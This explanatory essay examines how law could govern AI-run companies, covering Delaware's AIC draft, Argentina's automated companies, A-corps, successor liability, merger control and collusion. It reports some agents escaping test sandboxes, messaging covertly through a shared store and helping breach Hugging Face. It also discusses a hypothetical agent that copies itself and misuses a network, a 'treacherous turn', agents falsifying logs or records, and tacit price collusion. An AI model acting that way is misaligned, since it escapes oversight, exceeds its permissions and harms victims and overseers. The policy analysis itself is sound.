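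Competition law may give only limited protection against concentration. Authorities review mergers, but a company can grow without merging by starting more copies of its own agents.

Many small organisations wouldn't necessarily be better for workers. In one of Imas and colleagues' examples, twelve human specialists keep their jobs while AI coordination rises from 0.80 to about 0.85. At that point firms made up only of AIs become cheaper than firms made up only of people, and all twelve lose their jobs at once. The formula above puts the best size for those AI firms at only about eleven agents. If AIs instead join firms that also employ people, the human share can fall gradually.

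Having many organisations would not guarantee that they fail independently. Suppose twenty companies each have a 1% chance of a serious error in a given week. If the errors are independent, it is practically impossible for all twenty to fail in the same week. If all twenty run on copies of one model and share the same flaw, the chance that they all fail together is 1%. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but in the second, customers have nobody else to turn to when a failure happens. Hadfield and Koh give the Flash Crash of 2010 as a warning. Shares lost about $1 trillion in value within 15 minutes, and automated trading probably made the fall worse.

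Agents can also pass mistakes to each other, and agents with separate tasks can for a while become something like one organisation. Imas and colleagues describe an episode from July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, were taking cybersecurity tests. The agents found a shared store of software and used it as a message board, where they exchanged 70,000 messages and came to share false beliefs about how the test would score them. About 700 of them then helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

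Counting organisations can therefore be misleading, and the count depends on what the rules treat as an organisation. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) simulated 16 suppliers, 16 exact copies of their planning software and 8 customers. When each copy counted as a new supplier, the economy had 40 participants. When the original supplier owned the copy and licensed it out, it had 24. The agents did the same work in both versions, but different parties owned the copies and received the payments. A government could make an economy look less concentrated just by registering each copy as a business, without giving anyone new a say in what the copies do.

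Robin Hanson hoped that robots would keep using today's legal institutions, which protect people's property. In *Prefer Law To Values*, a post that Dai quotes in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, he compared living among robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property.

Dai thought that preserving those laws would probably be futile, since AIs able to merge would not need them among themselves. His reply is strongest if the AIs become one agent. Many organisations trading with each other will need some way to enforce contracts, and so will AIs that can't verify each other's goals. That supports Hanson only in part, because the AIs might settle their own disputes on an automated ledger in seconds and leave the human courts to human customers. They could then let those courts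 decay with little harm to themselves. If the AIs did merge, people's property would be safe only if respect for it was among the goals that went into the merger, so people would still be relying on the AIs' values.

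## Can an organisation run by AI be a legal entity?

No AI agent is a legal entity today, so if Alder's agent books space on a ship, the contract is Alder's. But an AI would get most of the practical benefits of legal status if the law let it run a company with no people in charge. Delaware and Argentina have drafted laws to allow this, and some scholars think American company law already allows it.

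### What American law allows now

Arbel and colleagues point out that a corporation's directors must be human in Delaware, where most large American companies register. The directors can let an AI agent do nearly all the work, but they remain responsible for overseeing it. A limited liability company (LLC) is more flexible because it doesn't need a board, and its owners, called members, decide mostly by contract how to run it.

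In 2015 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how somebody could use that freedom to put software in control. A person forms an LLC and signs an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a program decides. The person then resigns as a member, which leaves nobody who can overrule the program. The company still owns its bank account.

The resignation is the weak point, because many LLC laws dissolve a company that has had no members for a set time, often 90 days. Two such companies could avoid this by owning each other, so that each always has a member. The lawyer Matthew Scherer rejected Bayern's reading of these laws, and no court seems to have ruled on a company of this kind. ClawBank's agent Manfred isn't a test of the idea either, because a person apparently took responsibility for its company.

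Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, wanted to ban companies run by algorithms. According to Arbel and colleagues, he argued in 2018 that such companies would mostly be useful for crime, and he worried that they would move to wherever the rules were weakest. John Nay was more hopeful about the same legal gap. In 2023 he argued that the law in several states does not clearly prevent an AI agent from operating a company, and he is now helping Delaware to design a company for that purpose.

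Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, along with animals and parts of the natural environment. A court in Idaho therefore can't treat Alder's booking agent as a person. But these laws probably don't affect a company that the agent runs, because the legal person is then the company. Neither Delaware nor Argentina is proposing legal personhood for the AI itself.

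### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Under the June 2026 draft from the Delaware House of Representatives, an AI agent would manage an AIC and a single member would own it. The draft treats the agent as a "person" only in its role as manager. It also rules out both versions of Bayern's route, because an AIC with no member would dissolve and one AIC couldn't be the member of another.

Under the draft, only the member may start a lawsuit to enforce the company's rights, although Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that an AIC could sue at the agent's direction. The agent would run the business and could even decide to pay the owner a dividend.

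AICs would exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which the state can exempt businesses from particular rules. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each test could run for up to 24. Only companies and other organisations formed in Delaware could apply. A committee with ten voting members, including the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice, would choose among the applicants, and those it rejected could not appeal. Each applicant would have to show that it could switch the agent off. The Secretary of State could suspend a test at once and order the AIC to dissolve.

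An AIC could pursue any lawful purpose except banking, but it could test its service only with other organisations. For example, Alder could book freight for a manufacturer but not move a family's furniture. Before dealing with a customer, an AIC would have to disclose who owned it, when the test would end, and that the law limited the owner's liability. It would also have to explain that Delaware did not endorse the service, and that any dispute would go to the state's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law.

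The agent would have to record every action in a signed log, and the owner would have to keep the business's records for at least two years after the trial. State Representative Krista Griffith, who sits on the subcommittee behind the draft, said an attorney would review the logs, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). The law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) describes a further requirement that the agent check each planned activity against limits built into its software. Neither requirement is in the 2 June draft, so they may come from later plans.

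Fasken also raises the problem of an agent that can alter the evidence about itself. If Birch's agent enters the wrong tariff code and then logs the right one, the attorney will find nothing wrong. A checkpoint outside the agent's control, like the one in Zhu and Wang's system, would give better evidence.

Courts often need to know what a company knew or intended, which is difficult when no human made the decision. The draft therefore presumes that an agent knows any fact it holds or could derive from its training, and that it intended whatever consequences a sensible person would have foreseen. This could matter a lot after a split. If Alder and Alder Cold were both AICs and each kept a full copy of the old memory, each would presumably be treated as knowing everything in it, including a carrier's safety warning that neither agent had looked at for years.

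### What the owner could lose

The owner of an AIC would not normally be liable for its debts, but could be in cases of fraud, wilful violations of law, or business the owner should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. Owners would also remain responsible for their own conduct, so someone who set up an agent carelessly could still face a claim.

The other condition is that the AIC must be "adequately capitalised". Among other things, its assets must exceed the sum of its liabilities, including possible future ones, and a minimum amount that the Secretary of State would set. Suppose Birch became an AIC with $300,000 in cash and no other assets. It owes suppliers $40,000, its accountants put the possible customs fine at $180,000, and the minimum is $100,000. These come to $320,000, so its owner has to put in just over $20,000.

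If the fine is $1 million instead, the total rises to $1.14 million and Birch is $840,000 short. Read literally, the draft requires the owner to make up the difference, because members must add capital "as necessary", and it lets creditors enforce that duty. Another clause protects the member from having to pay the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court would have to decide how the two clauses fit together. If the duty to add capital takes priority, an AIC's owner would have less protection than the owner of an ordinary LLC, which is the opposite of what most critics fear.

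### Restructuring an AIC

The draft has no procedure for AICs to merge or divide, although ordinary Delaware LLCs can do both. If Alder and Birch were AICs, one parent company could still buy the entire interest in each and appoint the same AI agent to manage them. They would then share a manager but remain separate legal entities, each limited to its own stated purpose.

A split would take longer, and nearly all of the delay would come from getting Alder Cold approved. Each new service requires a separate approval, so Alder Cold would need its own application, fee and starting capital. The committee would have 30 days to decide and could extend that by another 30.

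The ban on one AIC owning another also appears to cover only direct ownership. An ordinary LLC may be the member of an AIC, and nothing in the draft expressly prevents an AIC from owning an LLC. An agent might therefore build a chain of AICs with an LLC between each pair. The committee could refuse to admit these AICs, but only if it asked who owned the LLC.

### The argument over Delaware's plan

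Supporters think AI-run business is coming whatever Delaware does, and that a small trial would show regulators how it behaves before it moves offshore. In WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’*, Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, said the state would be "irresponsible to ignore this". Norm Ai (2026), Nay's company, points out that the modern corporation and the public benefit corporation were also contested at first and then widely adopted. But these examples include only forms that succeeded, and those forms still had people in charge who could lose their jobs or go to prison.

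Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, objects that Delaware has no overall plan for the harm that AI-governed companies could cause. He hopes the committee would reject dangerous applicants, but sees little in the proposal to show that it would. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Patibanda-Sanchez, the Secretary of State, replied that the aim is to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability.

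Hoffman has a point about whether the AIC is needed. Alder's owner can already hand most of the work to AI agents and protect her savings with an ordinary LLC. The AIC mainly adds permission to operate without human managers, some exemptions from other rules, and protection from claims that treat the AI as her agent. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, thinks the likely result is an "overly generous liability shield" without a good policy reason, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. His criticism is strongest for bystanders, such as someone whose records the agent leaks, because they never agreed to the risk. A manufacturer that deals with an AIC gets a warning and can ask for a lower price or a guarantee.

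Security incidents, including the July break-in at Hugging Face, have sharpened the argument. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee behind the draft, replied that those agents escaped from technical sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, while Delaware's is a legal one. He compared the two to a firewall and a fire code. The comparison is fair, but Delaware's legal safeguards still rely on technical control, because they depend on an owner being able to switch the agent off.

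Money is part of Delaware's motive. Companies registered there pay more than $2 billion a year in fees and taxes, about a third of the state's revenue, and Fasken reports that the Secretary of State has mentioned the income AICs could bring. At the proposed tax of $1,000 a year, it would take 20,000 AICs to increase that $2 billion by 1%. A trial won't bring in that much, but Delaware is losing companies to Texas and Nevada and may want to be the first to register AICs.

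On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer that the plan could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for "reckless harmful actions". He asked for all documents on the plan by 9 November. He also drew attention to the state's partnership with Norm Ai. Delaware Public Media found that Norm Ai had received $10,000 for consulting in September. A lawyer at the firm Richards, Layton & Finger drafted the bill, according to WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency*. Meyer suggested that the letter was election politics and said he would wait a few days before responding.

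Some Delaware Democrats have doubts too. State Representative Frank Burns thinks the liability protection would encourage riskier models. At the end of October, the state's AI Commission still had questions about the draft and had not sent it to the governor or the legislature. The legislature returns in January 2027, and a bill would need three-fifths of each house to pass.

### Argentina's "non-human corporations"

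In a *Financial Times* article in June 2026, Argentina's President Javier Milei went much further, promising to keep AI unregulated, tax companies lightly and create "the non-human corporation", according to Inbenta's *Argentina's Javier Milei Pushes to Legalize AI-Run "Non-Human Corporations" With Zero Regulation* (2026). QOSHE's *Milei’s proposal to allow ‘non-human corporations’ run by AI causes concern* reports that the headline was an invitation for AI to "free itself".

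His government's bill is more conventional than that. Article 14, quoted in MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, defines an "automated company" as a company of any existing type that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no human staff for ordinary operation. The company is liable, with its own assets, for harm its systems cause. So the article gives a new label to a company that already has owners and legal personality, without making the AI itself an owner or a legal person.

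iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* reports that researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found the original bill even allowed AI agents to replace the human members of a company's board. But the same bill required human administrators for DAOs. It's odd to require a human administrator for an organisation whose members vote through code but not for one run entirely by AI.

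An official quoted in elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria* gave the example of an algorithm that writes news articles, which a newspaper could hire as a company. That company would pay for any damage from its own funds. The bill would also let companies adopt a generic purpose and would simplify mergers within a corporate group. An Argentine Alder could therefore expand into cold storage without asking a committee, and reabsorb a subsidiary more easily than an AIC could.

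Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, told senators that liability for automated companies would work as it does for any corporation and that Congress could adjust the law as problems appeared. In La Nación's *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, he cites people's everyday trust in Google Maps as a reason not to expect these companies to be less safe. But a driver decides whether to follow a route from Google Maps, while an automated company would act without a person approving its decisions.

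Critics asked who would be responsible if the damage exceeded the company's assets or the AI committed fraud. El Cronista notes that current law holds directors responsible. The Buenos Aires researchers added that the people behind a company have less reason to supervise it if they are too far removed from the consequences.

In his 2024 book *Nexus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari raises a more political objection to companies of this kind. He notes that American companies have free-speech rights that cover political spending, and asks what would stop AIs from incorporating and lobbying for more rights. Making the company pay for damage doesn't address this, because lobbying is legal. A human director would help only if she understood what the company was lobbying for and was willing to stop it.

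The government has since retreated somewhat. The Senate committee took the bill up again in August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*). That month Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, said they would seek to require automated companies to have responsible humans. A separate bill, Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, would combine automated companies with human responsibility and register companies within 24 hours. In early October the government's bill was still in the Senate.

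### The A-corp

Delaware and Argentina address who may run a company, while Arbel and colleagues start from a harm and ask which AI caused it. In their opening story, a man lets Claude fix his slow internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI tells the man that his network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then, some of the agents no longer exist, and the others deny responsibility.

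They distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity links an AI's action to the human behind it, much as banks must know who their customers are. "Thick" identity picks out the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals, so that the law can punish the agent that did wrong. They think thin identity is not enough, because owners can't foresee or watch everything their agents do. Similarly, if a Walmart employee committed murder, it would be perverse if the law could hold only Walmart liable.

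The A-corp is meant to supply both. Each A-corp is a legal entity with identifiable human owners and a unique digital certificate. An AI must present the certificate when it signs a contract or spends money for the A-corp. Otherwise, the action does not legally count as the A-corp's. The owners give the certificate to an AI manager, which can grant narrower permissions to other agents. Alder's manager might let one agent spend up to $5,000 on carriers and let another read invoices but not make payments.

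This gives a clear answer for contracts and payments. Harm is harder, because an agent that breaks into a network won't show its victim a certificate. Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough people to adopt A-corps voluntarily, so they want legal mandates at chokepoints such as access to computing power and to American markets. If every rented server had to belong to a certified A-corp, investigators could at least trace the break-in to whoever paid for the server. They might not be able to if the agent used stolen servers or servers in a country that ignored the rule. LoPucki raised this worry earlier, and Argentina's open competition for AI companies makes it look reasonable.

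### Would an A-corp become one agent?

Arbel and colleagues argue that self-interest will make a group of AIs share a goal, which a certificate doesn't do. An AI needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and A-corps will hold both. A manager that gives broad permissions to an AI with different goals may lose everything to it. So managers will test new agents, audit old ones, and share real control only with AIs that have the same goals.

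Some managers will get this wrong, and their A-corps will waste money, lose business and eventually run out of computing power, while better-organised ones survive. After enough of this selection, Arbel and colleagues expect most A-corps to behave like single agents with stable goals. A fine would then deter the whole A-corp, because it would take resources away from the goal that its most powerful AIs share.

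The first step assumes that a manager can tell what another AI wants, which is as hard as it would be for Alder and Birch to check a joint successor. An AI that hopes to take over an A-corp has a strong reason to pass the tests. The manager's own goals may also change. Some of Anthropic's Mythos 5 agents settled disputes by giving up their own goal for a rival's. A manager that did the same would hand control to an AI that wanted something else.

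Selection can also be slow. Suppose half of all A-corps lose 1% of their resources a year to disloyal agents, the other half lose 10%, and they are otherwise alike. The badly run half's share of total resources would take about 23 years to fall to 10%. If that half lost 50% of its resources every year, the same fall would take just over three years. Selection therefore removes the worst-run A-corps quickly, but those with milder problems can persist for decades. If A-corps can merge and split within hours, many may not last long enough for selection to affect them.

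A fine also has to be large enough to deter. Suppose an A-corp with $300,000 can gain $50,000 by filing false customs forms, with a 10% chance of getting caught. The fine would have to exceed $500,000 to make this unprofitable on average, but the A-corp can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is at most $30,000. It might lose nothing if it moves its money out first. Requiring minimum capital or insurance, or making the owners liable, would help, so thick identity still depends on thin identity.

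Arbel and colleagues list three objections to their own proposal. The first is that it treats software as if it were human. They reply that deterrence requires only behaviour that responds to negative consequences, not consciousness, and that even bacteria change course to avoid toxins. They have also built a simulation in which language models adjust their choices when legal penalties change. This is a good but incomplete answer, because a model that responds to a penalty in a short simulation may still overlook the law in the middle of a long job, when nobody has mentioned a fine.

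The second objection is the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and stops once nobody can punish it. This is more serious because the A-corp relies on the threat of taking the AI's resources away. That threat works against a company with one bank account in Delaware, but it would not work against one that had spread its money and servers across enough countries to survive losing what it held in any one of them. The A-corp would also have given the company a lawful way to acquire those assets.

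The third is that A-corps could produce an oligarchy or "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence as AIs take over the work it came from. Requiring human owners keeps the profits with humans, but there could be few owners. Owners could also keep their shares but lose control. If Alder's owner no longer understands the business and its manager earns her more every year, she has little reason to interfere, and after ten years she may not know how to do so.

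## Who answers for debts and harms after a merger or split, and who must approve it?

A damages award is only useful if the defendant still has the money when the court orders payment. Companies have long tried to move assets out of creditors' reach, and courts have several ways to pursue those assets. But an AI-run organisation could restructure several times before the injured person finds a lawyer.

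Suppose Alder's agent books an unrefrigerated lorry for vaccines that had to stay frozen, and the manufacturer sues for $1.8 million. Alder's owner responds by forming a new company, Cedar. Alder's agents copy their weights and memory to Cedar, move the customers there, and leave the damages claim with Alder.

### When debts follow the business

If Alder merged legally into Cedar, the manufacturer could claim from Cedar. The company that survives a legal merger takes on the other company's debts, including claims nobody has discovered yet.

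A company that only buys another's assets usually doesn't take on its debts. The seller's creditors can instead claim the money it received from the sale. If Cedar pays a fair $1.9 million for Alder's software and customers, the manufacturer can collect from that cash. In the United States, successor liability law makes four main exceptions.

| Exception | What a court looks for | Alder and Cedar |
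|---|---|---|
| Agreed assumption | A promise by the buyer, in words or conduct, to take on the debt | Cedar is liable if the sale contract includes the claim. It might also be liable if its agent, working from Alder's copied memory, promises the manufacturer to put things right |
| De facto merger | A sale with the effects of a merger: the same owners, managers and business, and a seller that closes | Likely if Alder's owner takes her payment in Cedar shares and Alder stops trading |
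| Mere continuation | The old company under a new name, with the same owners and managers | Likely if she owns both companies and only Cedar goes on trading |
| Fraud | A sale made to escape debts | Likely if the agents' logs show that they planned the move because of the claim |

No court seems to have applied these tests to a business that copied itself. If a stranger bought Cedar, Cedar's managers would know everything Alder's managers knew and behave the same way, which is more continuity than in any human takeover. But courts often give more weight to who owns the business. In *Cargo Partner v. Albatrans* (2003), a buyer had taken over a freight business's assets, but a federal appeals court applying New York law found no de facto merger because the owners had changed. By that reasoning, Cedar would probably not owe the debt if a stranger bought it.

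Alder could also keep its own copy of the agent and a few customers. Then it wouldn't have closed, and Cedar wouldn't be the only company left. A court may disregard a shell company kept open for show, but Alder would still have a fully capable agent doing real work.

A few states go further for injuries from products. In *Ray v. Alad* (1977), California's Supreme Court let a man who fell from a defective ladder sue the company that had bought the manufacturer's business and kept making the ladders. Most states haven't adopted this rule, and it's unsettled whether a booking by an AI agent counts as a product.

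### Splits that assign debts by law

Some laws let a company split and choose which successor gets each debt. Texas has allowed such splits since 1989 and calls them divisional mergers.

Johnson & Johnson is the best-known company to have used a division under Texas law to separate legal claims from a business. It faced tens of thousands of claims that its talc powder had caused cancer, which it denies. In October 2021 it divided its American consumer business in two. One successor received the products, and the other, LTL Management, received the talc claims and a right to draw on funding from the group. LTL filed for bankruptcy two days later, which paused the lawsuits.

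A federal appeals court ordered the dismissal of that case in January 2023 because LTL, which could call on about $61.5 billion, wasn't in financial distress. LTL filed again, with weaker funding, about two hours after the formal dismissal in April, and a judge dismissed the second case in July. In 2024 the group divided again and put a third company, Red River Talc, into bankruptcy. In March 2025 a judge in Houston rejected Red River's plan because the claimants' vote was flawed and the plan protected too many other parties from lawsuits.

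The division took days, but the litigation over the bankruptcies took about three and a half years. None of the three final rulings cancelled the original division. The company lost partly because it had promised LTL so much money. An AI-run organisation that copied the method but promised less money would avoid that objection but invite the accusation that it had cheated its creditors.

Delaware has let an LLC divide into two or more LLCs since 2018, and for an extra fee the state will process company filings within an hour. Each successor answers for the debts assigned to it in the plan of division, and all of them answer for any debt not assigned. If the division defrauds creditors, the creditors can claim from every successor. The company must also name a contact who, for six years, will tell any creditor which successor has its debt.

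European Union law gives creditors of public companies more protection. If the successor that received a debt doesn't pay, the other successors must, although member states may limit each one's liability to the net assets it received. Under a rule like this, Alder would gain little by giving the vaccine claim to a successor with no money.

### Getting assets back

Under fraudulent-transfer law, which most American states now call voidable-transactions law, a creditor can challenge a transfer on two main grounds. The first is that the debtor moved assets to hinder, delay or defraud creditors. The second, which requires no bad intent, is that the debtor received less than reasonably equivalent value and was insolvent or left with too little to carry on. If the creditor proves either, the court can cancel the transfer or make the recipient pay. Creditors usually have four years to act.

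If Alder gives Cedar $1.9 million of its $2 million for nothing, the manufacturer has a strong case. A claim over the weights is harder, because Alder still has its copy. But the uniform act that many states have adopted defines a transfer to include a licence, so giving Cedar the right to use the weights probably counts. The creditors' loss would be the fall in the value of Alder's assets. If Alder's software and records would have sold for $800,000 when only Alder had them, and for $150,000 once Cedar had them too, creditors have lost $650,000. No court seems to have valued a copied agent this way. Ordering Cedar to return the file would achieve little unless someone could prove that Cedar had kept no other copy.

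Under Texas law, assets pass to the successors in a divisional merger without any "transfer" having occurred. A literal reading would leave fraudulent-transfer law with nothing to cancel. But the same code preserves creditors' existing rights, and a bankruptcy judge in North Carolina has rejected the literal reading because it would make fraud easy.

Rapid splitting would make all of this harder. Suppose Cedar splits in two, and each successor does the same, for seven rounds in total. The $1.9 million is now spread over 128 companies with about $14,800 each. If it costs $20,000 to trace and sue one company, no single claim is worth bringing. The manufacturer could sue them together, and one owner behind all 128 would be good evidence of fraud. Recovering the money is harder if some of the companies have sold their assets to strangers, since the law protects buyers who paid a fair price in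 good faith.

Arbel and colleagues expect people to use AI agents to hide who is responsible, much as some now use subsidiaries of subsidiaries. Starting another instance of an agent is millions of times easier than creating a false corporate identity. The 128 companies would still need registration, but their agents could keep the accounts and answer letters at almost no cost.

Speed also matters before a judgment. In 1999 the US Supreme Court held that federal courts generally can't freeze a defendant's money just because someone is suing it for damages. A creditor who can point to a suspicious transfer has a better chance of getting a freeze, but has to discover the transfer first.

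### Does copying an agent count as buying a company?

Merger control protects future customers more than existing creditors, and it works best when authorities hear about a deal before it closes. A licence to copy model weights would probably need no US filing, whatever the price. According to Mondaq's *When Is A Transaction That Avoids HSR A Transaction For Avoidance?*, the FTC has long held that a non-exclusive licence, which leaves the seller free to use the technology and license it to others, is not an asset under the filing rules. Hiring staff doesn't require a filing either.

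In December 2025 Nvidia paid $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence to technology from Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, and hired Groq's chief executive, president and core engineers. Groq still exists, and the companies apparently didn't file for merger review. With AI agents, a single file of model weights could replace both the licence and the hiring, because the weights are the technology and also do the work of the staff.

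If Birch sells a copy of its customs agent, it keeps the original, so there may be two competitors where there was one. This could be better for competition than the Groq deal. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal complained that Groq's technology would fall behind without its engineers. The danger is that Birch will sign a side agreement to stop training the original or leave the market.

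The authorities can disregard a structure that companies use to avoid filing. In 1987 the builder Beazer bought $14.8 million of shares in Koppers, just under the $15 million threshold then in force, while a partnership it had formed bought more. Beazer later paid a $760,000 penalty. Mondaq argues that the authorities can disregard a structure only if it involves subterfuge and lacks economic substance, which isn't necessarily true of deals like Nvidia's.

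In the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), the two US agencies report an increase in unreported deals that in practice remove a competitor. They are considering whether the filing rules should cover hiring deals and "certain" non-exclusive licences. The limit to "certain" licences matters because every business that rents an AI model has a licence of some kind. A rule that covered only licences to copy the weights, from a company that then stops competing, would catch far fewer harmless deals. But the parties could get around it by agreeing to the licence first and letting the seller's business decline the following year.

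The ban on anticompetitive mergers still applies to deals below the filing threshold. It covers buying "any part of the assets" of a company if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially, as Mondaq's *US Antitrust Regulators Concerned With “acqui-hiring” In The Tech Sector* explains. A court could read "assets" more broadly under this ban than the FTC does in its filing rules, but it is undecided how a court would treat copied weights.

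A company can also grow large through deals that are each too small to report. An AI-run freight company might buy a hundred local brokers for $2 million each, from a hundred different owners, without having to file. The longer filing form that a Texas court struck down would have made companies list certain acquisitions from the previous five years, partly to expose such a series. But a company would have had to complete that form only when one of its deals was large enough to report.

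If Alder and Birch share a directing agent by signing management contracts with it, no shares or assets change hands, so they probably need no merger approval. They are even less likely to need it if they only align their own agents' goals. But if the two companies compete, either arrangement could break the Sherman Act's ban on agreements that restrain trade.

A separate rule bars one person from being a director or officer of two competing corporations above a certain size. US officials have applied it to investment firms that put different employees on rival boards. They might likewise object to two instances of one agent running two rival corporations, but they would have to persuade a court that the agent, or its supplier, is a "person" holding those offices.

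### Acting as one company too soon

When a deal requires a filing, the ban on combining early covers both beneficial ownership and operational control, according to the *XCL Memorandum Opinion* from the court that handled the EP Energy case. Under the contract in that case, EP Energy needed its buyers' approval for any spending above $250,000, according to Jones Day's *FTC Imposes Record Fine on Texas Energy Companies for Gun Jumping* (2025). The parties removed the buyers' early control rights after the FTC extended its investigation, but still had to pay the penalty.

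If Alder and Birch were large enough to have to file, their agents could still plan the merger during the wait. Testing a joint model on old shipments in an isolated system would probably count as planning. Letting a common coordinator approve Birch's real spending would closely resemble what EP Energy's buyers did. Training the joint model on both companies' current prices falls somewhere in between. If the companies compete, this would be a serious risk, because one company's prices may influence the other's decisions through the model even if the merger fails.

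The penalty is badly suited to fast agents because it is limited to a fixed sum for each day of violation. A team of people might need months to use a rival's secrets, while agents could copy and act on all of them within a day.

### One actor or several?

In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary can't conspire with each other under the Sherman Act. They have one economic interest, so an agreement between them is like a decision within a single firm. Lower courts have mostly extended this to two subsidiaries with the same parent.

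Alder and Alder Cold can therefore probably set their prices together while one person owns all of both. If she sells Alder Cold to a supermarket at noon, exchanging the same pricing messages could be a crime that afternoon. The sale may not change the agents, so somebody has to make sure they know about it.

*Copperweld* probably wouldn't protect copies of one model that work for rival companies. In *American Needle v. NFL* (2010), the Supreme Court asked whether an agreement joined "independent centers of decisionmaking", and held that American football teams were separate actors even when they licensed their logos through a joint company. Rival freight brokers with different owners and separate profits look like separate actors too, whatever software they use. Arbel and colleagues would count agents by their goals, so the copies might be one agent working for two companies. No court has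 had to choose between these two tests.

Even if the law treats the copies as separate, the Sherman Act requires an agreement between them, and identical agents may keep fees high without one. Suppose two brokers can each charge a high or a low fee. They earn $10,000 a day each if both charge the high fee, and $6,000 each if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low fee, it earns $14,000 and the other earns $2,000. An ordinary competitor charges the low fee because it earns more that way whatever the other does. But two identical agents may each expect the other to make the same choice. They then only have to compare $10,000 with $6,000, so both charge the high fee without communicating.

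Hadfield and Koh mention a related result from game theory, in which programs that can read each other's code cooperate in a game they play only once. They also cite experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and evidence from German petrol stations that adopted such software. One explanation is that the algorithms stop trying low prices too early, and making them explore more brings prices down.

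A court looking for messages between the companies would find none. It might have more evidence if both brokers had chosen the agent because its developer advertised that it avoided price wars. Hadfield and Koh call it "backdoor collusion" when a seller supplies competitors with agents that are good at keeping prices high. The customers' lawyers would still have to prove that the brokers were relying on each other to use the agent, and that neither had simply bought a good product.

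### Splitting to collect more benefits

Many rules give something to each person or company, so anyone who can multiply easily can collect more. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman raised this problem in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). If digital minds each had a vote and could copy themselves quickly, a group could win elections by making more copies. A guaranteed income for every mind could be exploited in a similar way. They were writing about possible future minds with moral claims of their own, but companies, which need no such claims, can already gain from splitting.

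In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a man was hit by a New York taxi whose owner had divided his business among ten companies, each with two cabs and only the minimum insurance of $10,000. New York's highest court held that this wasn't enough by itself to make the owner personally liable. Mixing up the companies' accounts is one of the mistakes that can lead courts to hold an owner liable. Agents could divide a fleet of a thousand vehicles among five hundred companies and keep all their accounts separate.

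Tax authorities have better defences. British businesses must register for value-added tax once their yearly sales pass £90,000, so ten companies with sales of £80,000 each might hope to avoid registering. But officials can treat them as one business if they have close financial, economic and organisational links. A single agent directing all ten would be good evidence of an organisational link. Officials might find no link, however, between agents that share a goal but have no common owner or contract.

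American bankruptcy law gives each creditor entity something close to one vote. A class of creditors accepts a plan if those in favour hold at least two-thirds of the voted debt and make up more than half of the voters. Suppose a bankrupt importer owes Birch $700,000 and owes ten other creditors $30,000 each. Birch has 70% of the debt but only one of the eleven votes. If it could divide its claim among eleven successors, they would have 11 of the 21 votes and could approve the plan alone. A judge can disqualify votes cast in bad faith, but only if somebody notices that Birch split its claim.

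A new company also starts with a clean record. After the vaccine accident, customers might avoid Alder but trust Cedar, which has the same agent and no history. Permanent records would prevent this, but Hadfield and Koh point to research in which erasing some records can improve results. For example, it can stop customers from crowding towards a few agents with long histories. They also warn that agents might falsify or sell their records, so Cedar could start with a good reputation bought from someone else.

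### What might close the gaps

The usual proposal is registration, and Hadfield and Koh describe two versions of it. Every agent that makes contracts could be registered to a person or company that answers for everything it does, but this conflicts with the usual reluctance to hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent. Alternatively, the agent could be a legal person with assets that a court can seize, which works only while the agent still has those assets.

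Arbel and colleagues propose a public register for A-corps, where a change of ownership would take effect only once recorded. Checking an agent's credentials would take perhaps 100 to 300 milliseconds, so each check would cost little. The larger costs would fall on businesses that have to install the system and turn away agents that fail the check.

Arbel and colleagues want registration to be compulsory because a pedestrian can't choose which company's vehicle hits him, some agents will lie, and some customers would rather not know whom they are dealing with. They would penalise both unregistered agents and the businesses that deal with them. Even a compulsory register of owners would not show changes inside companies, such as two rivals quietly adopting the same coordinator.

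A record of descent would also show which agent or company came from which. Zhu and Wang's ledger does this for permissions, and Delaware's six-year contact does something similar for debts. Keeping the record costs little, but somebody independent has to maintain it for it to be reliable, and companies may not want competitors to see how they are organised. The record would also miss any copy that nobody reports. A court that knew 128 companies descended from Cedar still wouldn't know from that alone how much each should pay.

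Capital requirements make splitting expensive. If every company had to keep $100,000 of its own, Alder's $2 million could support at most 20 companies, and 128 would need $12.8 million. Arbel and colleagues expect such costs to stop AIs from creating a new A-corp for every instance. They add that AT&T hasn't created millions of subsidiaries to deal with its customers, but AT&T would have needed people to run them, which weakens the comparison. The requirement would also keep out an honest founder with only $30,000, and the money would cover only a small part of a $1.8 million claim.

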